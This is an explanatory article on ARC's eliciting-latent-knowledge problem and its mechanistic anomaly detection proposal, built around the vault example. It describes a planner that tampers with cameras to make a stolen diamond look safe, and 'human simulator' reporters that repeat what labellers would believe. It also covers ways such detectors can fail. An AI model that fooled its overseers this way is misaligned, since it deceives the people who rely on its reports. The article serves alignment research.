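# How explanation-based tests of a model's knowledge classify sensor tampering and other deceptive observations

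## What is the problem with a predicted image of a safe diamond?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model that predicts the world well must contain, somewhere in its computation, information about events that its output leaves out. ELK is the problem of extracting that information, especially when a prediction looks good to a human but the actual situation is bad. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using a toy example of a diamond in a vault. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on alignment theory, published the report and has continued to use the vault example since.

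### The vault

The vault is a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that act on the room). Its owner can watch the diamond on camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The system's main component is the predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A planner runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted images look best. To define "best", people judge whether the diamond looks safe in predicted images, and another model learns to imitate their judgements so that the planner can score more plans than people could watch.

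Most useful plans are too complicated for a person to follow, but people can still judge the predicted result. Relying on that judgment is both the appeal of the approach and its weakness.

An honest plan might bolt the door before a thief arrives. The predictor then computes, roughly, that the bolt closes, the thief stays outside, the diamond stays on its pedestal, light from it reaches the lens, and the camera shows a diamond. Another plan might corrupt the camera's memory so that it keeps sending an old picture. In that case the predictor computes that the bolt stays open, the thief walks in, and the pedestal is empty, but the camera still shows a diamond. The two predicted images can match pixel for pixel, and because the planner scores only the image, it then can't distinguish the two plans.

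A planner that ranks plans by their predicted images may prefer tampering with the camera to protecting the diamond. Suppose bolting the door leads to an image of a safe diamond only 95% of the time, because some thieves pick locks, while freezing the camera's picture leads to one 99.9% of the time. The planner will freeze the picture, even if its search has no bugs.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of what it means for the predictor to "know" that the diamond is gone, but they offer working criteria. The question must concern something concrete in the world, the right and wrong answers must differ plainly, and the model's computation must have a feature that tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions by tracking it. The frozen camera case meets these criteria, because a predictor could hardly predict the image correctly after the theft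 unless something inside it represented that the camera had stopped showing the room.

Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras is a sensible first response, but they refuse to rely on it because a good enough planner may defeat any fixed set of sensors. An owner who keeps adding them is in an arms race with his own security system, which he would rather avoid. A human inspector who visits the vault and reports what he finds is just another sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates him and writes the report itself.

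### Asking the model

If the predictor's computation tracks the theft, developers could try to extract that information. The simplest scheme adds a second output, which ARC calls a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak system ran the vault and people can tell for certain what happened. Some of these cases involve blatant tampering. The developers hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

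To show how that hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a deliberately simple predictor that works as a Bayes net, a set of variables that each depend on a few others. They suppose that people also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor's net might have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A reporter that ARC calls the direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and sets the human variable to match. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

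| | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | On the pedestal | In the thief's bag |
| Predicted image | Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal |
| Human simulator's answer to "Is it there?" | Yes | Yes |
| Direct translator's answer to "Is it there?" | Yes | No |

The two reporters always agree in training, because the developers chose cases in which a person who watches the video gets the answer right. They earn the same score, so the developers can't tell from it which one they have trained. If the people who label the cases sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher, because it reproduces those mistakes and the translator doesn't.

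Better labels help up to a point. A trusted person could run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the outcome himself, since he knows what he did. If the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human might think of, an observer who thinks of three will probably miss the one the operator used, and a reporter that copies that observer will get the case wrong. But a reporter that copies an observer who checks all hundred would pass this training perfectly and still miss an attack that exploits some fact about transistors no human knows.

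Giving the labellers extra evidence has a similar weakness, as the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* illustrates. In one proposal, the labellers also see readings from a second, hidden set of sensors that the model is never asked to predict. A capable model may infer where these sensors are from the owner's past habits. The human simulator then predicts their readings too and computes what a person would conclude from the full set.

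Another proposal is to inspect the vault afterwards and check how quickly an experiment could turn up signs of tampering, on the theory that real tampering can be exposed faster than anyone could stage it from scratch. ARC's counterexample is a tamperer who keeps working to make the tampering harder to undo. Suppose that 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. A 200-step job then takes 10 steps to undo, but a 2,200-step job takes 210, which is longer than doing the 200-step job from scratch. The most thoroughly compromised vault therefore looks like the cleanest. (ARC's own example stops at 1,100 steps of tampering and 100 to undo, which is slightly too short to produce this result on its formula, but a longer job does produce it.) ARC claims only that such cases are possible and doesn't estimate how probable they are.

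Another approach is to keep the labels and change what training favours. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. It probably does when the predictor is small. But the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the dictionary becomes larger and the penalty favours the simulator. A penalty on computing time faces a related problem, though Christiano and colleagues considered this approach more promising and left the question open.

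The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and describes the main families of proposals along with their counterexamples. One idea is to penalise reporters for abrupt changes of answer. For example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, playing a film of the undisturbed room. In successive attempts the screen goes up in one second, half a second, a quarter, and so on, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The theft has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answers hardly change either, but the human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "there". The penalty can fail because situations that are close in the world need not be close inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not"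 barely changes a sentence but completely changes the situation it describes.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves the tie between the two reporters as a theorem. It represents the model's environment as a causal diagram in which some variables are hidden from the marker, who can reward answers based only on the visible ones. The paper defines an honest model as one that answers with the value to which it assigns the highest probability. An evaluation simulator answers with the value the marker would believe. This generalizes the human simulator, because the marker can be any checking procedure, not only a person.

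The theorem assumes that the marker makes no mistakes under any of the training conditions but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that training does not favor one model over another that does equally well, so it might produce any model whose answers are optimal under all the training conditions. Training might therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

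In the proof, matching the truth and matching the marker are different goals, but the same answers achieve both as long as the marker is always right. A model that aims to match the marker therefore does perfectly in training, and an indifferent training process may produce it. In conditions where the marker errs, that model makes the same errors. A companion theorem covers markers who already make mistakes in training. If those mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as always overlooking one kind of camera hack, then every fully capable model must be an evaluation simulator. This theorem needs extra technical conditions, including that the model's answers affect the environment only through the reward they earn.

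The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't *guarantee* honesty. They don't show that dishonesty is likely, and they couldn't from these premises, because the indifference assumption removes the facts about training that would determine how likely it is. Real training methods do have biases, such as favouring some kinds of function over others. Nobody has shown that those biases favour the direct translator, which was also the problem with the complexity penalty, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch there as a large part of the difficulty, so in that respect the theorem addresses an easier case than the one they worry about.

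The result does not apply to methods that look inside the model. The proof relies on an honest model and an evaluation simulator giving identical answers throughout training, but the two compute those answers differently. The honest model uses what it represents about the diamond, while the simulator uses what it represents about the video. If developers can see that difference, they have a reason to keep one model and discard the other, and the indifference assumption no longer holds. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, as a direction for future work. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded in 2021 that information beyond behaviour "seems necessary", though neither paper shows that inspection will succeed.

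### Asking why the model predicted a diamond

One suggestion in the 2021 report for a developer who can look inside the model is based on consistency. People have many expectations about how facts fit together. For example, a diamond that is in the room at minute ten is very probably still there at minute eleven. A reporter's answers across many cases should match such expectations, but the human simulator's answers sometimes don't.

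An innocuous-looking action, such as reading one memory location over and over, might in fact have a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, while the labellers would put that chance at 1%. Genuine defences of the diamond succeed 1% of the time in either case. When the action is taken, the predictor gives a good image a probability of about half. The human simulator has to explain those good images using human beliefs, which make tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both at once, although two unrelated events at those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, as unrelated events. A careful developer could notice the odd pattern in the simulator's answers and penalise it.

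A more elaborate simulator could learn to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared, and then both reporters would be consistent, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose structure inside the predictor that makes diamonds persist, while the simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues called the study of these "reasons for consistency" probably their most exciting approach, but admitted that it was "pretty vague". By a reason they meant, loosely, a way of verifying that a property holds. One can always run the model on thousands of inputs and check, which they call the "just because" reason. A better reason might be very short. If one neuron represents "diamond in the room at minute ten" and another represents "diamond in the room at minute eleven", a large weight between them explains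 most of the consistency.

The report's discussion of "narrow" elicitation (elicitation limited to plain questions with unambiguous answers) describes which cases the reasons for an observation should distinguish. Its example is footage in which people look safe. The naive explanation is that the people are safe and the camera recorded them. Alternatively, the data may not come from the camera, the camera may point at a moving picture, or the people may be automata, actors, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these alternatives breaks the normal chain of causes, and the footage still looks normal only because someone worked to make it look that way. Similarly, a chair usually looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because nothing happened to it. If somebody swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, that explanation is wrong, however good the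 copy.

Narrow elicitation only has to reveal that the usual explanation fails, not how the swap worked. It also applies only where people have a usual explanation. If Bob is asked for a random number and tiny machines nudge his neurons towards "seven", Christiano and colleagues don't expect narrow elicitation to catch it, because "it was random" is all the explanation anyone had. But they do want to know if a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain produces the word "Paris" when he is asked for the capital of France, because the usual explanation, that he learned the answer, is then false.

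About a year later, this line of thought had become the main research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2021 the reasons were a means of choosing between reporters, but ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* drops the reporter and asks why the predictor's own output is an image of a diamond. This output needs explaining because its millions of pixels are in a very particular arrangement, the views from several cameras are consistent, and the diamond keeps its place and shape from one frame to the next.

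One explanation for the prediction is that engineers trained the model to match reality, and real cameras record these patterns. ARC calls this the teleological explanation. It is true, but it doesn't show whether the diamond in the vault is safe, because it fits the tampering plan just as well. The same training taught the model to predict what cameras record, and a frozen camera also records a diamond.

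The mechanistic explanation describes why a model's weights, applied to a particular range of inputs, produce this pattern. It can leave out the model's history without losing anything, because the weights already determine everything the model will do. The explanation varies from model to model. A crude predictor might have objects built in as basic items that stay put unless something moves them, with the diamond as one of them. A predictor that simulates physics has no such item, and the diamond persists on screen because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. In both models, a prediction that comes from a frozen camera takes a different route through the computation.

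ARC concedes that it has no adequate definition of "explanation" yet. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove from the weights of a large physics simulator that a diamond present now will probably be present a moment later. ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, an estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and that remains open to revision afterwards. In an invented example, a model predicts a diamond on each of two cameras in 60% of cases. Without further information, the heuristic estimate is that both show a diamond in 36% of cases. Then someone finds that a quantity inside the model, the diamond's position, is used to produce both predicted images, and the estimate rises to nearly 60%. The shared quantity explains the agreement. Unlike a proof, the estimate could still be undermined by a later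 discovery, which might lower it again. ARC also names causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, another alignment organisation, as a possible alternative. It tests an account of a network by swapping internal values that the account treats as interchangeable and checking whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

Finding such explanations in a large network is a separate problem, and the Alignment Research Center thinks there is a good chance that no method will work. If one did, the proposal is to find the mechanism behind good-looking images in cases that people trust, then check whether the same mechanism explains each new prediction of a safe diamond.

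## How does the test decide whether a prediction was made for the normal reason?

A trained network probably has more than one way of producing images of a safe diamond, which makes it harder to check whether the usual mechanism produced a new prediction than if it had only one. The Alignment Research Center imagines a network with a thousand different heuristics that each explain why an image stays the same from frame to frame.

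Some of the mechanisms may also be bad ones, such as camera tampering. Even if nobody tampers with a camera in any of the trusted cases, a good predictor may give tampering a small probability, so the best explanation of its output includes tampering too. That explanation accounts for the image from a frozen camera just as well as for the image from a working one, so a test that used the whole explanation would accept both images as normal.

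### The procedure

ARC therefore compares a new prediction with parts of the explanation. Paul Christiano, who wrote the November 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, gives the procedure in its appendix:

1. Pick a regularity in the predictor's output, here "the diamond often appears safe", and find an explanation π of it on the reference distribution (the trusted cases, where a diamond that looks safe is safe).
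2. Choose a tolerance ε above the share of the regularity that comes from bad reasons, such as tampering or a fake diamond, on that distribution.
3. Collect every sub-explanation of π (a part that keeps some of its mechanisms and ignores the others) that still explains at least 1 − ε of the regularity. Christiano calls these "plausibly good".
4. For a new input on which the predictor shows a safe diamond, work out how much of that prediction each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the input's score.
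5. Treat a low score as possible tampering. A planner that uses the test then chooses only among plans that look good and score well.

The developers don't have to identify the bad mechanisms, as long as they believe that all of them together are rare on the trusted cases. The test treats any mechanism rare enough to be one of them as bad.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, ARC researcher Mark Xu gives the example of two sensors that can both report a diamond because of random noise. This almost never happens on the trusted cases, so assuming that it never happens loses perhaps one part in a thousand of the explanation, and the test allows that assumption. On an input where noise did set off both sensors, the same assumption loses the whole explanation. The test looks for cases like this, where ignoring a mechanism loses almost none of the explanation on average but all of it for one particular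 prediction.

(In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano states the last step backwards. He calls an input potentially anomalous if one *can't* find a sub-explanation that covers the trusted cases and misses the new one. The post and his other comments flag the input when such a sub-explanation exists, which is the version that fits the rest of the procedure.)

Developers also have to decide which computation to explain. Xu suggests including the predictor and whatever judges that its images show a diamond, but leaving out the planner that generated the action. The test then concerns how the diamond comes to appear on camera. An unusual planning process doesn't affect the result, although an honest but novel defence can still cause trouble when its effects pass through the predictor.

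### What it means to explain one prediction

Step 4 depends on being able to tell how much of a single prediction an explanation accounts for. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an easy case. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that travels diagonally. In the example, two sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and a model predicts their readings by simulating the grid. Each sensor fires in 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, the first would fire and the second would fire exactly 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time.

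The explanation is that a glider sometimes forms and crosses both sensors with nothing in its way. To test whether this explains a particular pair of firings, one checks whether a glider formed in the model's simulation and had a clear path. If either claim is false, the sensors fired for some other reason.

The vault example works the same way. The usual explanation starts from the claim that the diamond stays on its pedestal. Under a tampering plan, the predictor computes that the diamond leaves, so the explanation fails at its first claim. Few explanations of a real network will break down into such neat claims. ARC is "tentatively optimistic" that the check extends to other heuristic arguments. It thinks the check can work at least for cumulant propagation, which carries averages, variances and more complicated statistics of a model's internal values through its computation.

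The test also requires finding π, and methods for doing this are at an early stage. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, prove guarantees only for wide networks with random weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) replaces π with a measure of how far two inputs depend on the same parameters.

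A sub-explanation can ignore a mechanism without deleting a whole part of the network. In another comment, Christiano describes replacing a quantity that the model computes with its average over the trusted cases. His example is a model that considers whether to tell the truth and, in training, always decides to. To apply the same replacement to the vault, suppose the predictor always computes whether someone has overwritten the camera's picture, and on the trusted cases the answer is almost always no. A sub-explanation that fixes the answer at "no" explains those cases about as well as before. On a new input where the answer is yes and the diamond is gone, it leads to an image of an empty pedestal, so it fails to account for the predicted diamond and the input gets a low score.

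### The rule for separate reasons

The post illustrates the test with reasons that never overlap, and in that setting the rule has an exact form. Let there be *N* reasons why the diamond can appear safe, and let reason *k* produce that appearance in a fraction *p*ₖ of the trusted cases. The diamond then appears safe in a fraction

*P* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_N

of them. A set *S* of reasons is plausibly good if

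Σ *p*ₖ (over *k* in *S*) ≥ (1 − ε)*P*.

Equivalently, the reasons outside *S* may have a total probability of at most ε*P*. A sub-explanation can leave things out within this limit.

Now take a new input *x*, and let *r*ₖ(*x*) be the share of its prediction that is due to reason *k*, so that the shares add up to 1. The score is the smallest share that any plausibly good set covers:

score(*x*) = min over plausibly good *S* of Σ *r*ₖ(*x*) (over *k* in *S*).

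If the prediction is due wholly to one reason, *j*, a set that contains *j* explains all of it and a set without *j* explains none. The score is therefore 0 if some plausibly good set leaves *j* out, and 1 otherwise. Of the sets that leave *j* out, the one with the highest total probability keeps every other reason, for a total of *P* − *p*ⱼ. It is plausibly good when *P* − *p*ⱼ ≥ (1 − ε)*P*, so the test flags the input exactly when *p*ⱼ ≤ ε*P*.

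Suppose that all the bad reasons together have a probability of at most ε*P*. A sub-explanation can then leave out all of them and still be plausibly good. If an input's causes are all bad, this sub-explanation explains none of it, so the test gives the input a score of 0. If only some of the causes are bad, the sub-explanation covers exactly the good part. The score is a minimum over plausibly good sub-explanations, so it can't exceed the share of the prediction that is due to good reasons.

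To catch all the tampering, the test needs the combined probability of the bad reasons to fit within the allowance. Suppose the allowance is 0.0009 and there are two kinds of tampering, each with a probability of 0.0006. Either kind fits within the allowance on its own, so the test flags an input due wholly to one of them. Their combined probability exceeds it, so an input due half to each gets a score of 0.5, even though both causes are tampering. If a single kind of tampering has a probability above the allowance, the test passes it.

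The post is slightly inconsistent in how it uses ε here. It limits the total probability of the bad reasons to ε, but it allows a sub-explanation to miss only a fraction ε of the regularity, or ε*P*. With *P* = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, bad reasons that total 0.00095 are within the limit but exceed the allowance of 0.0009. The gap is much wider if good images are rare. With *P* = 0.01 and the same ε, the allowance is only 0.00001. Measuring the bad reasons as a share of the regularity, as in step 2 above, removes the mismatch.

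### A worked example

In an invented example, the predictor shows a safe diamond in 90% of the trusted cases, for five separate reasons, and the developers set ε at 0.001. A sub-explanation may leave out reasons that account for up to 0.0009 of the 0.9, so it must account for at least 0.8991.

| Why the diamond looks safe | Probability | Total for the other four reasons | Verdict on a case with this cause |
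|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disturbs the vault by day | 0.5 | 0.4 | Pass |
| Nobody disturbs the vault by night | 0.3944 | 0.5056 | Pass |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.005 | 0.895 | Pass |
| A burst pipe drives a thief away | 0.0005 | 0.8995 | Flag |
| A thief tampers with the camera | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | Flag |

Guards stop thieves in only one case in 200, but an explanation without guards would keep only 0.895, which is too little. Every plausibly good sub-explanation must therefore include guards, so the test passes any case in which a guard saved the diamond. A sub-explanation can leave out both tampering and the burst pipe, because together they total only 0.0006.

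The burst pipe is a false alarm because the diamond was safe. The test has no information that distinguishes a rare harmless mechanism from a rare harmful one. On the reference distribution, it flags one good image in 1,500, and five out of six of those flags are false alarms. These false alarms matter little to an owner who has many plans to choose from.

These results depend on ε. At 0.01, the allowance rises to 0.009 and the test flags the guard too. At 0.0001, it falls to 0.00009 and the test doesn't flag the tampering. An owner who knew the probabilities in the table could choose 0.0003, which flags the tampering but not the burst pipe, though if he knew which row was tampering he wouldn't need the test. He knows only an upper limit on how common the bad reasons are, so he will probably set ε well above their true share to be safe.

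A predictor may also be unsure how a plan will play out. If 70% of a good-looking prediction is due to a guard stopping the thief and 30% to the thief tampering with the camera, the plan scores 0.7. The post doesn't give a score below which the planner should reject a plan. That threshold presumably depends on how much the owner minds losing the diamond.

### The simplest explanation or the worst case

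Before adopting this worst-case rule, ARC hoped to find the *simplest* explanation that covers most of the regularity and to trust that it would leave out the odd cases. *Finding gliders in the game of life* compares the two approaches. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and acorns (another small pattern, which expands as it evolves) account for the remaining 0.01%. The scientists want a glider detector, so they require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of the correlation.

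The older approach is to find the simplest argument that exceeds 99.9% and hope that it doesn't mention acorns. The newer approach is to look for *any* argument that exceeds 99.9% on the trusted cases but doesn't cover the new example. If the new example is an acorn, an argument without the part about acorns still reaches 99.99%, so the test flags the example. ARC thinks searching for the simplest argument works better than other ways of steering a reporter towards honesty, but doesn't think it always works.

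The two approaches agree in the vault example. The reasons "undisturbed by day", "undisturbed by night" and "stopped by a guard" add up to 0.8994, which is enough, so the simplest sufficient explanation leaves out the other reasons. But the approaches can differ if the predictor handles quiet nights and frozen cameras with one shared rule, "repeat the last picture". The shortest explanation might just state this rule, which would unintentionally cover tampering too. A longer explanation, that the picture repeats because the room hasn't changed, covers quiet nights but not frozen cameras. The simplest-explanation approach ignores this longer explanation, but the worst-case search can use it if it is among the explanations searched.

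Christiano writes in reply to a commenter that a single explanation is enough to flag a new case if it covers the trusted cases but not the new one. The test can therefore still detect tampering when other explanations cover both the tampering and the trusted cases.

A later formal version of the test leaves out the worst-case step. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns its best estimate of that quantity. Here the quantity is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it does its task. Without arguments, the algorithm has no information about the model's structure and should estimate a high loss, as for a network with random weights. Developers look for arguments that make the estimated average loss on the training cases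 low, which means the arguments explain why the model does well there. Then they take a new input on which the model also does well and estimate the model's loss on it from the same arguments alone. If the estimate is high, the model is doing well for some other reason, and they flag the input.

In a made-up example, the arguments bring the estimated average loss down from 0.9 to 0.03. On a new input, the model's actual loss is 0.02, but the arguments lead to an estimate of 0.6, so the developers flag it. If one of the arguments were about tampering, though, the estimate for a tampering case could be low, and the test would pass it. The 2022 procedure guards against this by letting the search drop that argument.

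The worst-case approach requires a harder search, over the 2^*N* possible sets of *N* reasons. Finding the lowest score for an input with mixed causes is a version of the knapsack problem, in which the reasons left out must fit within the allowance ε*P* and remove as much of the prediction as possible. For an input with a single cause, comparing two numbers is enough, but explanations of real networks will not have such separate parts.

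Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, worried that it would take a second AI to judge whether the first was reasoning normally, and then perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. Finding π and a suitable sub-explanation are search problems whose answers one can check formally, and he thinks this makes them safer to hand to a machine than an open-ended judgement of whether something looks odd. Finding a sub-explanation that covers the trusted cases but not the new one justifies a flag. However, the search may fail to find one because it is too weak, and the plan would then get through.

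### False alarms from many small causes

The rule *p*ₖ ≤ ε*P* doesn't account for how many reasons there are, so the test can flag far too much. In Christiano's example, a billion factors ("perhaps a billion different types of object permanence") contribute equally to the diamond's apparent safety, and ε is one in a billion. If the diamond looks safe in a new image because of type 79,927,168, a sub-explanation can leave out that type and remain plausibly good, so the test can't distinguish this case from tampering.

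Christiano describes the false alarms on ordinary cases as mild and manageable, but in this example the test flags *every* case. Each type has a probability of exactly ε*P*, which is small enough for a sub-explanation to leave it out. Each sub-explanation misses at most a billionth of the regularity, but the test uses a different one for every input. The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. At ε = 0.001, a model with 1,000 equally common heuristics fails on every input, while a model with 999 passes on every input because each heuristic is then slightly too common to leave out.

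In general, each reason the test flags accounts for at most a fraction ε of the good images in the reference distribution. With *N* reasons, the test therefore flags at most a fraction *N*ε of those images. False alarms are sure to be rare only if ε is much smaller than 1/*N*. This helps explain why Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the problems ARC still has to solve.

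Christiano's first proposed fix is a smaller ε. If ε is half a billionth, none of the billion types is rare enough to leave out, but the developers then need trusted cases in which bad reasons account for less than half a billionth of the good images. His second is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons for success occur in roughly their normal proportions. He doesn't explain how this would help, but developers could score the plans as a group. If the reasons behind the group's good images match the reference distribution, every plausibly good sub-explanation covers at least 1 − ε of those images, however many reasons there are. A group of plans that all relied on the same rare form of tampering would score 0.

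Xu gives a more optimistic estimate in the interview with Filan. He supposes that developers have a million cases in which nothing bad happened, record every mechanism that operated in them, and flag any other mechanism from then on. If new cases come from the same distribution, he expects a false alarm about once in a million cases, since a more common mechanism would already have appeared. When an alarm goes off, people can inspect the case and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to the list.

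The estimate holds for any one mechanism but not for many rare ones taken together. If a billion mechanisms are equally common, a million cases can include at most a million of them, and at least 99.9% of new cases will involve one that those cases didn't include. Xu's figure therefore holds only if mechanisms are few and general. He gives some reason to hope they are, because a model that has learned to add will use the same method on larger numbers than it has ever seen, and the test shouldn't treat that as anything new.

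### Special-casing

Even a model with only a few general mechanisms runs into trouble if a sub-explanation can divide them however it likes. Take a quiet day in the vault, with a probability of 0.5, and suppose that the dust on the floor forms a particular pattern on one such day in a million. One could split "nobody disturbs the vault by day" into two reasons:

- nobody disturbs the vault by day, and the dust lies in this pattern (probability 0.0000005)
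- nobody disturbs the vault by day, and the dust lies in some other pattern (probability 0.4999995)

A sub-explanation that leaves out the case with this dust pattern does almost as well as the full explanation on the trusted cases, but it fails on any new input with that pattern. The test would therefore flag an ordinary day because of its dust. Every input has some feature or combination of features rare enough to cause the same failure, so the test would flag every input.

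*Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the problem using arbitrary conditions on the grid, such as one numbered cell being on and another off. It points out that proofs allow the same trick, because one can prove that *Y* is common by proving that *X* is common and that *X* implies *Y*, even if the proof that *X* implies *Y* never uses *X*. Christiano's post compares what ARC wants to picking terms out of a sum. ARC wants to avoid something like a trained classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily.

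A preference for simple arguments might rule out such splits, since the condition about dust lengthens an argument for no benefit. ARC isn't pursuing that approach. It hopes instead that the structure of explanations will rule them out, and suggests two ways this could happen.

One option is to disregard conditions that the argument doesn't use. For example, the argument that light from an undisturbed diamond reaches the lens never uses the dust. An explanation that mentions only days with other dust patterns would still count as covering a day with a new pattern, because every step of its argument still works. But the argument that a guard stops the thief does use the guard's presence, so it doesn't cover a night without a guard.

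The other is to settle on one explanation π first and allow only parts of it. If π contains nothing about dust, neither do its parts, so nobody can later add a condition about dust to exclude an inconvenient case. In the comments, Christiano treats this as the main proposal, but he would prefer to consider all explanations of the trusted cases if ARC can find a way to do so without causing false alarms.

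ARC calls both remedies plausible but leaves open whether either works. Restricting the search to parts of π also makes the choice of π more important. If the process that finds π builds it from a million special cases, its parts will be special cases too, and the false alarms will return. If π lumps tampering together with something common, no part of π will distinguish the two.

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues still count cherry-picked arguments among the main obstacles. In their example, a quantity is the sum of many terms, and an argument computes all the positive terms but none of the negative ones. They don't know whether the estimating algorithm should return the sum of the positive terms or should have to detect the selection. They mention "surprise accounting", which penalizes an argument for every computation it contains, so that a short general argument scores better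 than an exhaustive list of cases. They expect this to help in the search for good arguments, but it would not prevent a cherry-picked argument from skewing the algorithm's estimate.

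## Which deceptions does the test catch, and on what grounds?

In the vault example, the Alignment Research Center takes the normal explanation to be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. For a video of the diamond, this comes to a chain of four links:

1. A diamond is on the pedestal in the first frame.
2. Nothing disturbs it enough to move it or rearrange its atoms, so the same diamond is there in the last frame.
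3. Light reflects off it in the same way throughout.
4. The camera picks up that light and turns it into the picture.

A deception breaks one of these links, and the picture then looks right only because another factor compensates for the break. The test flags the prediction if that factor is rare enough on the trusted cases for a sub-explanation to leave it out.

### Fakes, false feeds and replicas

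Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so that no frame shows the theft. The third and fourth links still hold, since light reflects off an object on the pedestal and the camera records it faithfully. The second link fails, because the object in the last frame isn't the one in the first. The picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light in almost the same way, and the normal explanation includes no such robber.

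The chain breaks only at the moment of the swap. After that the camera shows a stable fake, so if the footage began a minute after the swap, the second, third and fourth links would all hold for the fake. To detect a fake that was there from the start, developers need an explanation of why the object looks like a diamond, as well as an explanation of why the picture stays the same.

When the robber replaces the camera's feed, the fourth link fails because the camera no longer captures light from the pedestal. The test would flag a replaced feed even if the diamond were safe, for example if a technician played yesterday's footage during a repair. The picture would look the same if the diamond were gone, so it isn't evidence that the diamond is there. The test is right to flag the picture, but the flag doesn't prove a theft.

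In a comment under the Alignment Research Center's post, Charlie Steiner imagines a reverse heist, in which a con man copies your diamond, then forges evidence that he swapped the copy for the original in your vault and that you covered up the swap. The public believes he has the original, and he sells his copy for a fortune. Steiner doesn't apply the test to this case, but your vault should pass, because your diamond never moves and so all four links hold. An inspector who relied on the forged evidence would instead conclude that your diamond had been stolen.

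A replica that matches the diamond down to the position of every atom is harder to classify, because the arrangement of atoms really is the same in the first frame and the last. In its post, the Alignment Research Center says that the second link still fails, because the normal explanation includes the reason the arrangement lasts. A diamond's atoms sit in a deep potential well, so they settle back into place after a small jolt, and only a large input of energy can rearrange them. The theft was a huge disturbance, and the arrangement survived it only because the robber deliberately reproduced it. The usual stability of matter, which explains nearly all the trusted cases, doesn't explain this one.

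Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If a robber managed it, Christiano thinks one could plausibly define what he did as not stealing the diamond. The semantics don't matter to Christiano because he is mainly concerned with situations in which people appear to be safe.

### Coincidence

The picture can also mislead by accident. Suppose a thief knocks a glass ornament off a shelf on his way out, and it lands on the pedestal at an angle that makes it look like the diamond. The second link fails just as it does with a fake, and the test should flag the prediction for the same reason. Such accidents are rare, but they matter because a planner that searches through enough plans may find one that causes such an accident.

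The Alignment Research Center's post mentions a "massive coincidence" as a possible reason for a good picture but doesn't work through one in the vault, and instead proposes a simpler case for experiments. A model turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image by reading the bits as instructions to draw lines, circles, squares and so on, and a detector checks for a square near the centre. When the detector fires, it is usually because an instruction drew a square there. If the image is busy enough, though, the detector sometimes fires because four unrelated lines happen to form one. The goal is to distinguish these cases by examining the computation, since one instruction produced the square in the first case and four did in the second.

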